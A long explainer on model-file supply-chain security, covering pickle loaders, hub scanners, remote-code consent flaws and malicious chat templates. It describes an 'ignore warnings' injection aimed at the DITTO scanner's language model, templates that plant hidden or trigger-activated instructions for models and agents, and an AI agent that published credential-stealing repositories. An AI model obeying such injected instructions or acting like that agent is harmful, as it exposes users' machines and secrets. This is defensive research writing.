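Programmers who write their own restricted loaders often get the enforcement wrong. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) explains that pickle has no official specification, so programmers have to work out its rules from Python's source code. The paper found 14 differences in behavior among the three programs in Python that read pickles. It also cites *Pain Pickle* (Nan-Jung Huang et al., 2022), which found insecure custom loaders in 25% of the projects it studied. PyTorch's loader has had two serious flaws, but it is a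 better choice than a home-made one because it has developers who fix them.

### Models that the loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues checked how many models the restricted loader would reject, using the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their survey. Without running the pickles, they listed every callable the files used and compared the results with PyTorch's default allowlist. They could not download or analyse the files from 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one pickle the loader would reject. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

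The figure may overstate the problem slightly because it counts a repository if any of its pickles would fail, and some publishers include a pickle of their training settings that isn't needed to use the model. The rejected files used only 36 different callables that were not on the list. Many came from large libraries, including NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers, and the rest came from small libraries with few users.

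Adding all 36 to the default list would make every PyTorch user accept functions that only a few models need. Java's developers had the same problem when one filter had to cover every part of a large program.

Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the protection off. Models for flair, a text-analysis library, use callables that are not on PyTorch's list, so its maintainers set its loading function to allow unrestricted pickles. Users of flair therefore lose the protection without being asked. One affected model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues found it harmless, but they had to check it by hand, reading both the model's operations and the library's source code.

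This choice led to a published vulnerability, CVE-2026-3071, in February 2026. The security company HiddenLayer told flair's developers on 11 December 2025 that a malicious file could run code through one of the library's loading functions. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2026), the company had received no reply by 8 January, wrote again on 12 February and published its findings two weeks later. The GCVE record lists version 0.4.1 and all later versions as affected.

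Unrestricted loading is a documented option in PyTorch, so the flaw belongs to flair, which chose that option for files from strangers.

Other programmers switched the protection off when the new default broke their software. In March 2025, less than two months after PyTorch 2.6 appeared, *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025) changed two lines in a copy of the speech program Coqui TTS so that it loaded pickles without restrictions. The stated purpose was compatibility with the new version. The repair is understandable, but it undoes the security improvement.

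A library can instead add the few classes it needs to the allowlist, as Nvidia does in Megatron Core, its software for training very large models. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function that registers the library's own safe classes with PyTorch, and a separate restricted loader for one kind of saved data that accepts only the types Megatron Core can write. This takes more work than switching the protection off, but Nvidia's developers know what their software saves, so users do not have to guess which classes to allow.

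### Exceptions that users cannot judge

If a library has not registered its classes, the person loading the model must decide whether to allow them. PyTorch's error message includes the name of the rejected callable and two ways to continue. The user can switch off the protection, which according to the message "will likely succeed", or add the callable to the allowlist with the command provided. The message includes a warning to do the first only if the user trusts the source of the file, and the second only if they trust the callable.

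This advice is correct, but most people who need it cannot follow it. Someone who knew the source was trustworthy would have much less need for a restricted loader. To trust a callable, the user has to know what it does with any input, because whoever made the file chooses the inputs. The user must also consider how the callable could be combined with everything else on the list.

The names are little help. Hugging Face's *flair/ner-multi* lists six callables found in the pickle of another flair model. They include builtins.int, which makes a whole number, and flair.data.Dictionary, a class from the flair library. A user who has not read flair's code can tell from the second name only where the class comes from. The name builtins.getattr looks as ordinary as builtins.int, but Qin and colleagues describe this function, which fetches part of an object by name, as potentially harmful. Some legitimate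 object-recognition models nevertheless use it when they are loaded.

PyTorch has a function that lists the names in a checkpoint that need approval, so that users do not have to discover them one error at a time. Because the function examines the file without running it, it misses some types that appear only during loading. A user may therefore approve the whole list and still get another error.

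People probably learn to approve these requests without much thought, because they can't use the model until they approve the callable. Most of the rejections they see will involve harmless models, and the error looks much the same when a file is malicious. PyTorch lets programmers limit an approval to one section of a program, but the simpler command keeps the callable on the approved list for files loaded later.

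An organization can configure PyTorch to use the restricted loader for every call to torch.load, even where a library's code specifies unrestricted loading. With this setting, flair's models would fail to load instead of loading without protection. The organization could then convert the model, have an expert review the callables it needs, or choose a different model.

### Working out the list from the source code

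Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to generate the allowlist automatically. PyTorch's default list is the same for every model, but a model made with flair needs different callables from one made with a speech library. PickleBall therefore produces a separate policy for each library and kind of model.

The program that saved a model is usually private, so PickleBall cannot examine it. But the library's source code is public and defines the class the finished model should belong to. From that definition, PickleBall can work out most of what a benign file needs.

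Suppose a library has a class called Model, which contains a Tensor. The library's designer has specified that Python should rebuild a Tensor by calling a function named read_weights. PickleBall builds the policy like this:

1. It begins with Model. The class has no special function for rebuilding it, so PickleBall adds it to the list of permitted imports.
2. It looks at what a Model contains, finds a Tensor, and puts that class in a queue to examine next.
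3. It finds that a Tensor needs read_weights, so it permits pickles to import that function and to call it.
4. It examines the inputs to read_weights. The only one is a file name, which is plain text, so there is nothing more to add.

A real library has many more classes, and PickleBall continues until the queue is empty. It keeps the list of permitted calls separate from the longer list of permitted imports, because a pickle may need to refer to many classes but call only a few functions.

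PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle machine with a version that enforces the policy and blocks forbidden calls. If the file contains an import that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in for the object and continues loading. Any later attempt to use the stand-in causes an error. This lets a model load even if it includes unneeded leftovers from training, such as the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusted the weights). PyTorch's loader would reject the whole file.

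Generating a policy took at most 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries they tested by hand, because their tools could not analyze parts of it. For PyTorch's own complicated code, they reused the list from its restricted loader.

### How well PickleBall worked

The researchers tested PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader on 252 harmless models from those 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded and then gave the same result as without protection. PickleBall succeeded with 201 (79.8%) and the restricted loader with 157 (62.3%). Both blocked every malicious model.

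| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (objects in pictures) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (objects in pictures) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PyTorch's loader accepted either all of a library's models or none. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries, and the overall percentages depend heavily on how many models the researchers included from each. PickleBall makes a large difference for flair users but none for users of most of the other libraries.

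YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent names, since a model may refer to a class by a shortened name while the policy lists the full one, but Qin and colleagues emphasise that YOLO models use customized or potentially harmful callables, such as getattr. Developers could make PickleBall recognise shortened names without weakening its protection, but allowing a dangerous function would let attackers use it.

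Of the other failures, three PyAnnote models and one flair model used training information that the policy had left out. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only to support old files. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, then opened a second pickle that the policy did not cover.

PickleBall increased loading time by an average of 2.62% compared with the version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the slowdown compared with ordinary loading could be greater.

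PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, which is encouraging but does not show that it would stop a determined attacker. Of the 84 files, 82 came from two existing scanners, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. None was designed to get past PickleBall. The files relied on functions that a legitimate model does not need, such as those that run operating-system commands, so any reasonable allowlist should have stopped them.

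Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm using only permitted callables, by choosing unusual inputs or calling them in an unexpected order. This would be a gadget chain like those used against Java. PickleBall's policies leave some room for such an attack because they permit more callables than models use. The YOLOv11 models in the test imported 63 callables and called 11 of them, while the policy allowed them to import 1,816 and call 61.

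In 2025 the researchers knew of no attack of this kind against PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted loader. This is weak evidence that PickleBall is safe, because it is a research tool that attackers have had little reason to study. *Pain Pickle* describes ways to defeat allowlists in other software, but against a well-built loader its method requires a person to inspect the permitted callables by hand. Nobody has found a reliable way to automate that inspection, so although PickleBall can generate a policy in 30 seconds, an expert may still have to judge whether the policy is safe.

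## Scanning models on a hub

A restricted loader protects only the people who use it. A model scanner inspects a file without loading it, so a hub can scan each upload once for everyone who might download it. But the scanner only flags suspicious files. Somebody still has to decide what to do with them, which is hard when most of the flags are false alarms.

### What Hugging Face scans

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each change to a repository triggers a scan of its files, which can take a few minutes. One of the scanners is ClamAV, Cisco's free antivirus program. For years ClamAV could detect ordinary malware but not malicious pickles, so Hugging Face also runs PickleScan, an open-source tool that lists the functions and classes a pickle would import. In 2025 Cisco extended ClamAV to detect deserialization attacks in common model formats and began scanning every public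 file on the hub.

Hugging Face also shows results from three outside scanning services. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has been on the hub since October 2024. It flags any code that a model could run, even if the code looks harmless, because attackers can disguise harmful code. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Because Guardian flags models that could run code or look suspicious, those 51,700 models may include very few attacks.

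The software-security company JFrog takes nearly the opposite approach. To reduce false alarms, its scanner analyses the code in a model file for signs of malicious use, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. Guardian and JFrog's scanner can therefore give different results for a file that runs harmless code, even when both work as intended.

The newest addition is VirusTotal (2025), a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. Its results have appeared on the hub's file pages since October 2025. VirusTotal is also adding support for PickleScan and Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, so several clean results on one page may partly come from the same tool.

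### What the labels mean

Hugging Face keeps a deliberately unsafe model, *unsafe-model*, for testing. Its page carries the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe" and lists the pickle's only import, a function that runs Python code supplied as text.

PickleScan labels a pickle by checking its imports against lists of dangerous and harmless names. A pickle is "unsafe" if any import is on the dangerous list, and "safe" if every import is on the harmless list. The "caution" label seems to cover the rest, which import a name on neither list. Hugging Face does not audit Python packages to compile these lists. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the company maintains them "in a best-effort manner" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

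A file may also have no label because its scan is waiting to start, is still running, or has failed. In their survey of popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle-based files without a valid scan result, about 7% of those they identified. One belonged to an IBM model with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

They also counted the labels on the 8,859 files that did have results.

| Label | Files | Share |
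|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) likewise estimates that about 98% of "unsafe" flags on Hugging Face are mistaken.

An "unsafe" label does not stop anyone from downloading the file, as JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* noted in 2024. In Qin and colleagues' sample, automatic blocking would have stopped no attacks and cut off access to 21 harmless files, one of them in a repository with about 600,000 monthly downloads.

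The warning is also easy to miss, because it appears on the website and many people download models with a program. One such user asked about this in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*. The reply pointed to an option that returns the scan results along with the list of files, so an organization that knows about the option can check the results before downloading anything.

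Publishers can also have trouble reporting wrong labels. The incident-response centre CIRCL found an "unsafe" warning on some of its models, including one that rates the severity of software flaws. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, it asked how to report the mistake. The person who answered was not sure of the procedure and suggested an email address from the documentation.

### How PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling judge a file

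PickleScan reads a pickle's instructions without executing them and checks the name of each import against a denylist of dangerous names and a list of harmless names that works as a partial allowlist.

ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist but covers more formats. Besides dangerous calls in pickles, it looks for Keras Lambda layers and risky TensorFlow operations, and it grades what it finds by severity. In a demonstration for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, ModelScan reported no issues in a clean PyTorch model. The author then added an instruction to read the user's cloud-computing credentials. The altered model still made its usual predictions, but ModelScan rated the new instruction "Critical".

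Scanners with different denylists flag different models. In an early scan of more than 400,000 Hugging Face models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe.

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. It can scan a file in advance or enforce its list while the file loads. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes changes the company made for people who work with AI models.

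All three tools assess a pickle mostly by the names it imports, which do not show how the file uses the imported functions. YOLO object-recognition models, for example, use getattr to reconnect their own components, but an attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous. A scanner that flags getattr will raise false alarms about YOLO models, and one that ignores it may miss an attack.

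To measure false alarms, Qin and colleagues ran the scanners on 706 models that they had inspected and found harmless. PickleScan flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. It failed to scan nine, so the rate among those it could scan was 25.4%. The sample slightly inflated PickleScan's rate because it included the 21 files that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe". Without these, the rate was 22.8%.

Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could scan. Its default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in types, is too short for almost any real model. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms, but it couldn't scan about 30% of the files.

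### When a scanner and a loader read a file differently

A scanner has to predict what a loader will do with a file. The two are usually separate programs by different developers, and they may interpret an unusual file differently. An attacker can then make a file that looks harmless or unreadable to the scanner but still runs code when the victim loads it.

A scanner that parses an entire pickle file before checking it will give up on a corrupted file without analyzing its contents. Python's unpickler instead executes each instruction as it reads it, so malicious code placed before the corrupted part will already have run when the unpickler reaches the error. The scanner's failure to parse a file is therefore no evidence that the file is safe to load.

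In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that exploited this difference. Each contained code that would connect the victim's computer to a machine the attacker chose and give that machine control. Each pickle was also broken, so loading it would end in an error. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and it stopped when the check failed. Python's pickle machine does not check first, so it would have run the malicious code before reaching the broken part.

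The researchers confirmed this with a harmless test file. PickleScan reported an error but not the dangerous function, and loading the file ran the code.

The two models were probably experiments. They did not imitate any popular model, and PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them because of their unusual packaging, which may also have helped them escape the scan. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a demonstration of a technique than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

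ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and the findings became public in February. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles.

### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

The repair addressed one kind of mismatch between PickleScan and the software that loads models. On 2 December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) described three more flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

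| Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | PickleScan judged a file's type by its name, while PyTorch looked at its contents |
| CVE-2025-10156 | PickleScan gave up on archives that failed an integrity check, while PyTorch loaded them anyway |
| CVE-2025-10157 | PickleScan recognised a forbidden module only by its exact name, so it rated parts of that module as merely suspicious |

The flaws in the first two rows arise because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently. The flaw in the last row is a gap in a denylist, and would have existed even if PickleScan had read every file exactly as PyTorch does.

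JFrog reported all three vulnerabilities on 29 June, and PickleScan's developer fixed them on 2 September in version 0.0.31. Users who updated promptly were protected for three months before JFrog published its full account.

In the first two cases, PickleScan failed to finish scanning the hostile file, and the danger came from people or programs that treated the failed scan as a clean one. PickleScan returns separate codes for scans that find nothing, find malware or fail, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A script that checks only for the malware code will let through files whose scans failed. JFrog advises organizations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This is good advice and would remove few models, since PickleScan could read about 98% of the files in Qin and colleagues' tests.

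By late June 2026, stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* listed 22 published flaws in PickleScan, seven from 2025 and 15 from 2026. Many of the 2026 entries concern old versions, so the increase does not show that PickleScan was getting worse. Going by their descriptions, about 15 of the 22 involve a dangerous function that PickleScan failed to recognise, usually because it was not on the denylist. In the rest, PickleScan misread or skipped part of a file.

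One function missing from PickleScan's denylist could fetch any other function by name, including every function the list was supposed to block. Oracle's and Jackson's developers had a similar problem and kept adding Java classes to their denylists. OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-456*, for a flaw fixed in PickleScan 1.0.4, suggests treating unknown imports as dangerous or switching to an allowlist.

JFrog opposes strict allowlists, arguing that they slow developers down and tempt them to turn the protection off. It considers a denylist maintained by full-time researchers a better compromise. JFrog sells the work of such researchers, but Fickling's results support its complaint, since a scanner that rejects nearly every model is unusable. Those results don't show that all allowlists are impractical, however. PyTorch's restricted loader has a longer list and would have rejected 15.4% of the repositories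 in Kellas and colleagues' survey. PickleScan flagged a larger share in the test on 706 models, although the samples were different.

### A scanner that examines how functions are used

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to address both the disagreements between programs and the reliance on names. It examines a pickle-based model in four steps:

1. It asks the real loading software, such as PyTorch, to open the file. The software finds the pickle inside in its usual way, and DITTO takes over just before the pickle would run.
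2. It works through the pickle's instructions. It carries out the routine ones, but for an import, call or alteration outside PyTorch's allowlist it only records what would have happened.
3. It discards the parts of the record that have nothing to do with those operations. This cuts the average length by 89%, to about 28,000 tokens.
4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the pickle is only rebuilding a model and explains its reasons.

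DITTO accepts getattr in a YOLO model because the record shows that it fetches an ordinary component of the network. The record for one malicious model in the tests had 258 entries, of which DITTO kept two. Those two showed the pickle calling a function to run the attacker's text as Python code.

The researchers tested the scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results, because a language model's output can vary for the same input.

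| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The columns for flagged and missed files leave out any file that the scanner could not read. The older tools all failed to read seven of the malicious files, which the researchers had packaged in ways that another study had found to defeat scanners. PickleScan's score of 0% therefore holds only if users reject every file that it fails to scan. Accepting those files would have let in at least seven of the 92 attacks.

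DITTO caught all 92 malicious files, but this sample is too small to rule out a true miss rate of about 3%. A scanner that missed 3.2% of all attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 92. The three runs of DITTO add little evidence because they used the same files.

Even that estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the benchmark, which the researchers assembled themselves. They took 83 of the malicious files from the collection used to test PickleBall and made the other nine. Two of those nine use a new way of hiding which function a pickle will call. ModelScan missed both, and Fickling crashed on them. Testing a scanner on attacks that defeat its rivals is reasonable, but it makes the new scanner look better by comparison.

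DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on its language model, which is normally a version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of these were demonstrations that ran a command to print a message, which the language model apparently did not classify as harmful. With a small version of Google's Gemini, DITTO made no mistakes. Anyone who changes the language model therefore needs to test the scanner again.

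The language model also caused 20 of the false alarms across the three runs. In seven of these, the model's explanation described the file as harmless, but its verdict was the opposite. In the other 13, the record did not contain enough information to establish whether the file was harmless.

An attacker could also put text in the pickle to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. The researchers tested this by hiding an attack among more than 800 harmless entries and adding an instruction to ignore warnings, but DITTO still detected the attack. The researchers describe the test as preliminary, and attackers who could scan their own files repeatedly would have many chances to find better wording.

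### A detector trained on examples

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what share of a file's instructions each of pickle's 68 instruction types makes up. It then uses machine learning to tell malicious files from harmless ones by these proportions. It needs no list of forbidden functions or separate policy for each library.

The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face and labelled them by hand, 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most of the malicious files and most of its alarms are correct. SafePickle scored 90.01%, while ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal scored between 7.23% and 62.75%. SafePickle also detected all nine files in a set that other researchers had designed to evade scanners.

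SafePickle's F1 score fell to 81.22% on the files collected for PickleBall, which were not part of SafePickle's own dataset. PickleBall scored 76.09% on the same files. The PickleBall paper reports that the tool blocked every malicious file, so its lower score probably comes from rejecting harmless ones. Because F1 counts both kinds of error, a detector can get a higher score while letting more attacks through. For a company deciding what to load, a missed attack may do far more harm than a rejected model.

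SafePickle also learns from existing attacks. Nine evasive files are too few to show how well it would detect attacks by people who know how it works.

### One malicious file in 10,000

Malicious files made up about 9% of DITTO's benchmark and 11% of SafePickle's. They are much rarer on a hub, so a scanner with the same error rates would have a much larger share of false alarms there.

Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner always catches it. If the scanner also flags 0.7% of the harmless files, as DITTO did, it produces about 70 false alarms for each malicious file it catches. At PickleScan's rate of 25.1%, it produces about 2,510.

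| | 0.7% false alarms | 25.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 10,000 files | 70 | 2,510 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1 in 71 | 1 in 2,511 |
| Time to review the alarms, at ten minutes each | 12 hours | 418 hours |

In DITTO's benchmark, about 92 of every 99 alarms were real. On this imaginary hub, with the same scanner and the same error rates, only one alarm in 71 would be real. The 0.7% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it rests on about seven mistakes in 959 files. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.5%, which would mean 30 to 150 false alarms.

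A reviewer with 2,510 alarms would need more than ten working weeks to find one attack. After several hundred harmless files, most people would also expect the next one to be harmless and look at it less carefully. JFrog similarly says that false alarms "desensitize" security teams to real threats. It claims that its own scanner produces 96% fewer false alarms, which would leave about 100 in this example.

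Nobody knows what proportion of files are malicious, and the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on it. If one file in 100 were malicious, a scanner with DITTO's error rate would produce about 69 false alarms for every 100 true ones, so a reviewer could take each alarm seriously. A company might see a proportion that high if it scanned only files from unknown publishers that already looked suspicious.

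The PickleScan figure also depends on what counts as an alarm. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted unfamiliar imports as well as dangerous ones, since they credited PickleScan with catching two attacks that it had flagged for an unfamiliar import. A reviewer who looked only at files Hugging Face labeled "unsafe" would have far fewer alarms to check, with 21 mistaken labels among 8,859 files, or about 24 per 10,000, compared with 70 for DITTO. But that reviewer would miss any attack that PickleScan rated as merely suspicious, and CVE-2025-10157 allowed attacks to receive that rating.

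### Why a hub should scan anyway

Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little time, about a fifth of a second per file for PickleScan on a laptop. PickleScan flagged every malicious file it could read in DITTO's benchmark, and most of those attacks were of known kinds. When a hub scans uploads, an attacker has to find a new method, which may stop working when the scanner's developers hear about it. Otherwise, the attacker could upload a well-known attack unchanged and leave it on the hub until a victim complained.

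A hub is also a good place to scan models, because it can use the result of one scan to warn everyone who later considers downloading the file, including people who have never heard of pickle.

Better tools can reduce the number of alarms that people must review. DITTO could examine 10,000 files on one laptop in about 12 hours, leaving perhaps 70 for someone to review, each with a short record of the suspicious operations. An organization could instead run PickleScan first, then use DITTO only on the files that PickleScan flagged or failed to read. That would take about four hours, but this approach would miss any attack that PickleScan passed as safe.

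A scan result is most useful as a reason to refuse a file. If a scanner flags a pickle or fails to read it, an organization can usually look for a safetensors copy instead of investigating. If the scanner finds nothing, the file has only passed a check against known attacks, so the organization should still open it with a restricted loader.

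## Checking the code and settings published with the weights

Loading a model can run untrusted code even when its repository contains no pickles for a scanner to detect. A Python file in the same folder as a safe safetensors file may copy the user's passwords before the loader reaches the weights.

Besides the weights, a reviewer has to check the Python files, configuration, chat template and tokenizer files. Python files can do anything the user's account can do, and the configuration can determine which of them run. Chat templates and tokenizer files rarely give an attacker control of the machine, but they can change the model's input and the output the user receives.

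### Python files and the consent option

Publishers add Python files mainly when a model's design is too new for Hugging Face's Transformers library to support. With Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, they may also need custom code to combine existing components in an unusual way.

Both libraries refuse to run such files by default. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that loading stops with an error that gives the file's name, a link to it, and the option that will allow it to run, `trust_remote_code`.

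Permission to run the code published with the weights is a yes-or-no choice. It does not limit what the code can do once it starts or record which version of the file the user read. Someone who agrees because of one small, harmless class has also agreed to run everything that class imports.

A reviewer should therefore follow the imports and read every file they lead to. Code that defines a model mostly does arithmetic on tensors, so it has little reason to open a network connection, read stored credentials, start other programs or download more code. A publisher whose code needs to do any of these should be able to explain why. People cannot read compiled code in the same way, so if the repository includes any, the reviewer needs to get the source code or choose a different model.

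The description page is also worth checking if it asks the user to run a script. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a repository that, in May 2026, reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and other secrets, but victims had to start it by hand. The consent option has no effect on a script that the user runs separately.

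### Malicious repositories from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described a campaign aimed at people who allow remote code without reading it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent designed to attack computer systems had published a fake version of a Llama model. If someone loaded the model and allowed its code to run, the code would have sent the attacker the passwords and keys available to the program that loaded it. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

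Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published another model, this time without weights. It contained no pickle for the hub to scan and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's credentials had reached the attacker.

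The fake Llama also carried malicious pickles and a chat template written to run code. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickles, and Transformers blocks the template. A user with current software and default settings was safe from all of these attacks.

The presence of custom code was also a simpler clue. Transformers has supported Llama models for years, so an ordinary variant doesn't need custom code.

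### Configuration that chooses the code

The configuration file describes the network and can name the class that builds it, including one in the repository's own Python files. It can therefore determine which code runs without containing any code itself, much like the type labels that attackers used against Jackson. Diffusers has a similar file that lists a class for each component of the model.

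The reviewer should read every configuration file, including those in subfolders, and look for values that name a Python file, a class or another repository. If the model is a variant of a well-known one, comparing its configuration with the original's is quicker than reading it on its own. The differences should be few, and each should have an obvious purpose. Pluto Security also recommends rejecting unexpected settings whose names begin with an underscore, since Python programmers use that prefix for values that outside code should not set.

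Checking the repository for Python files is not enough, because its configuration can load code from elsewhere. In 2026, this happened even to users who had refused remote code.

### When refusing consent did not work

The Transformers library used to copy almost every setting in a downloaded configuration into its internal settings, including some that publishers were not meant to control. One of these could make the library fetch a kernel, a piece of code that speeds up part of the network, from any repository on the hub and import it. A hostile model could therefore run code without a warning, even though its own repository contained no suspicious Python file.

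Pluto Security reported this flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to Hugging Face in February. It says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional kernels package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change made in 4.56.0. Both list version 5.3.0 as the fix.

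According to Pluto Security, people downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times before the fix came out. But far fewer machines were open to attack, because the attack also required the kernels package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. Pluto Security replies that machines with the package are the most valuable targets, since they tend to be the servers that run models for companies. That is a fair point, but it doesn't change how many machines were exposed.

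Hugging Face fixed the flaw by adding two internal settings to a denylist, so a configuration can no longer change them, and by making the library ask for consent before it loads kernels from outside an official collection. The consent check should stay effective longer than the denylist because it applies however a kernel's name reaches the loader. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of settings, and the history of Jackson and WebLogic supports that view.

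The fixed version came out on 4 March 2026, which Pluto Security counts as ten days after the report. The public advisory followed 81 days later, on 24 May. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among routine fixes, without giving its severity or consequences. An organization that updates only when it sees an advisory could have been exposed for those 81 days even though the fix was available. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

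GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on 3 June, describes another flaw in Transformers, this time in how version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures. The library took the answer to the consent question from the model's own configuration, so a publisher could give consent on the user's behalf.

Three flaws in Diffusers had a common cause. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then separately determined which code to load. If the two steps produced different results, custom code could run without the user's consent. Similar problems had occurred when PickleScan and PyTorch interpreted the same file differently.

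| Flaw | Severity | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader treated a file as custom code, but the check did not |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The publisher could change the repository between the check and the full download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check looked at the wrong repository, or did not run because the model was already on the user's disk |

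Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes all three flaws, which affect earlier versions, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026), OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) gives 1 May. Users who updated promptly had almost three months' protection before Zaban and Shani published their full account on 27 July. Anyone updating now should choose a version later than 0.39.0, because of the separate flaw that let a repository's index point outside the model's folder.

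CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit. The gap between the check and the download lasted less than a second, and users who already had the files were not vulnerable. An attacker could not reliably target a particular person, but might succeed against a few of the many people downloading a popular model.

The developers repaired Diffusers by moving the check to the one function that all custom code must pass through, much as Java's developers did when they built filtering into the language.

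Zaban and Shani also found a weakness in Transformers that affects people who do consent. With some ways of loading a model, the publisher could replace the code after the library had read the configuration. The library would print a warning about the new file and then run it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

The option is still useful because it stops the ordinary route, which the AI agent's repositories relied on. But PyTorch's restricted loader was also supposed to be safe, and it failed in 2025. Pluto Security reasonably concludes that people should treat loading a model as running code, whatever option they have set. Zaban and Shani connect their findings with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's own systems, where an intruder also exploited files that people tend to regard as data.

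### What a chat template can add

A chat template marks who wrote each part of a conversation, and may also add standing instructions, the date or descriptions of tools the model can use. Publishers who do not use GGUF usually keep the template in a separate file or in the tokenizer's settings. No library requires consent before using it.

Most templates are programs written in a language called Jinja. Unrestricted Jinja can let a hostile template run code on the machine. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, and C++ programs such as llama.cpp use a restricted engine with no Python behind it. Some servers still use plain Jinja, so operators should check whether theirs does.

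A sandbox does not stop a template from adding instructions to the conversation, because templates normally add text. The model then receives instructions that the user didn't write and can't see in the chat window. A model that can only chat may mislead the user, and an agent with permission to run commands may carry out the instructions.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) credits Pillar Security with demonstrating this in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues later tested it on 18 models and four programs that run them. Their tests included instructions that stayed dormant until a certain phrase appeared.

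A dormant instruction is hard to find by trying the model out. The reviewer can print the finished text for a few sample conversations to see anything the template always adds, but has to read the template, which is usually short, to find what it adds only sometimes. A template may legitimately look for special markers in a message, but it has little reason to respond to an ordinary phrase in the user's question. Commands and web addresses are also suspicious.

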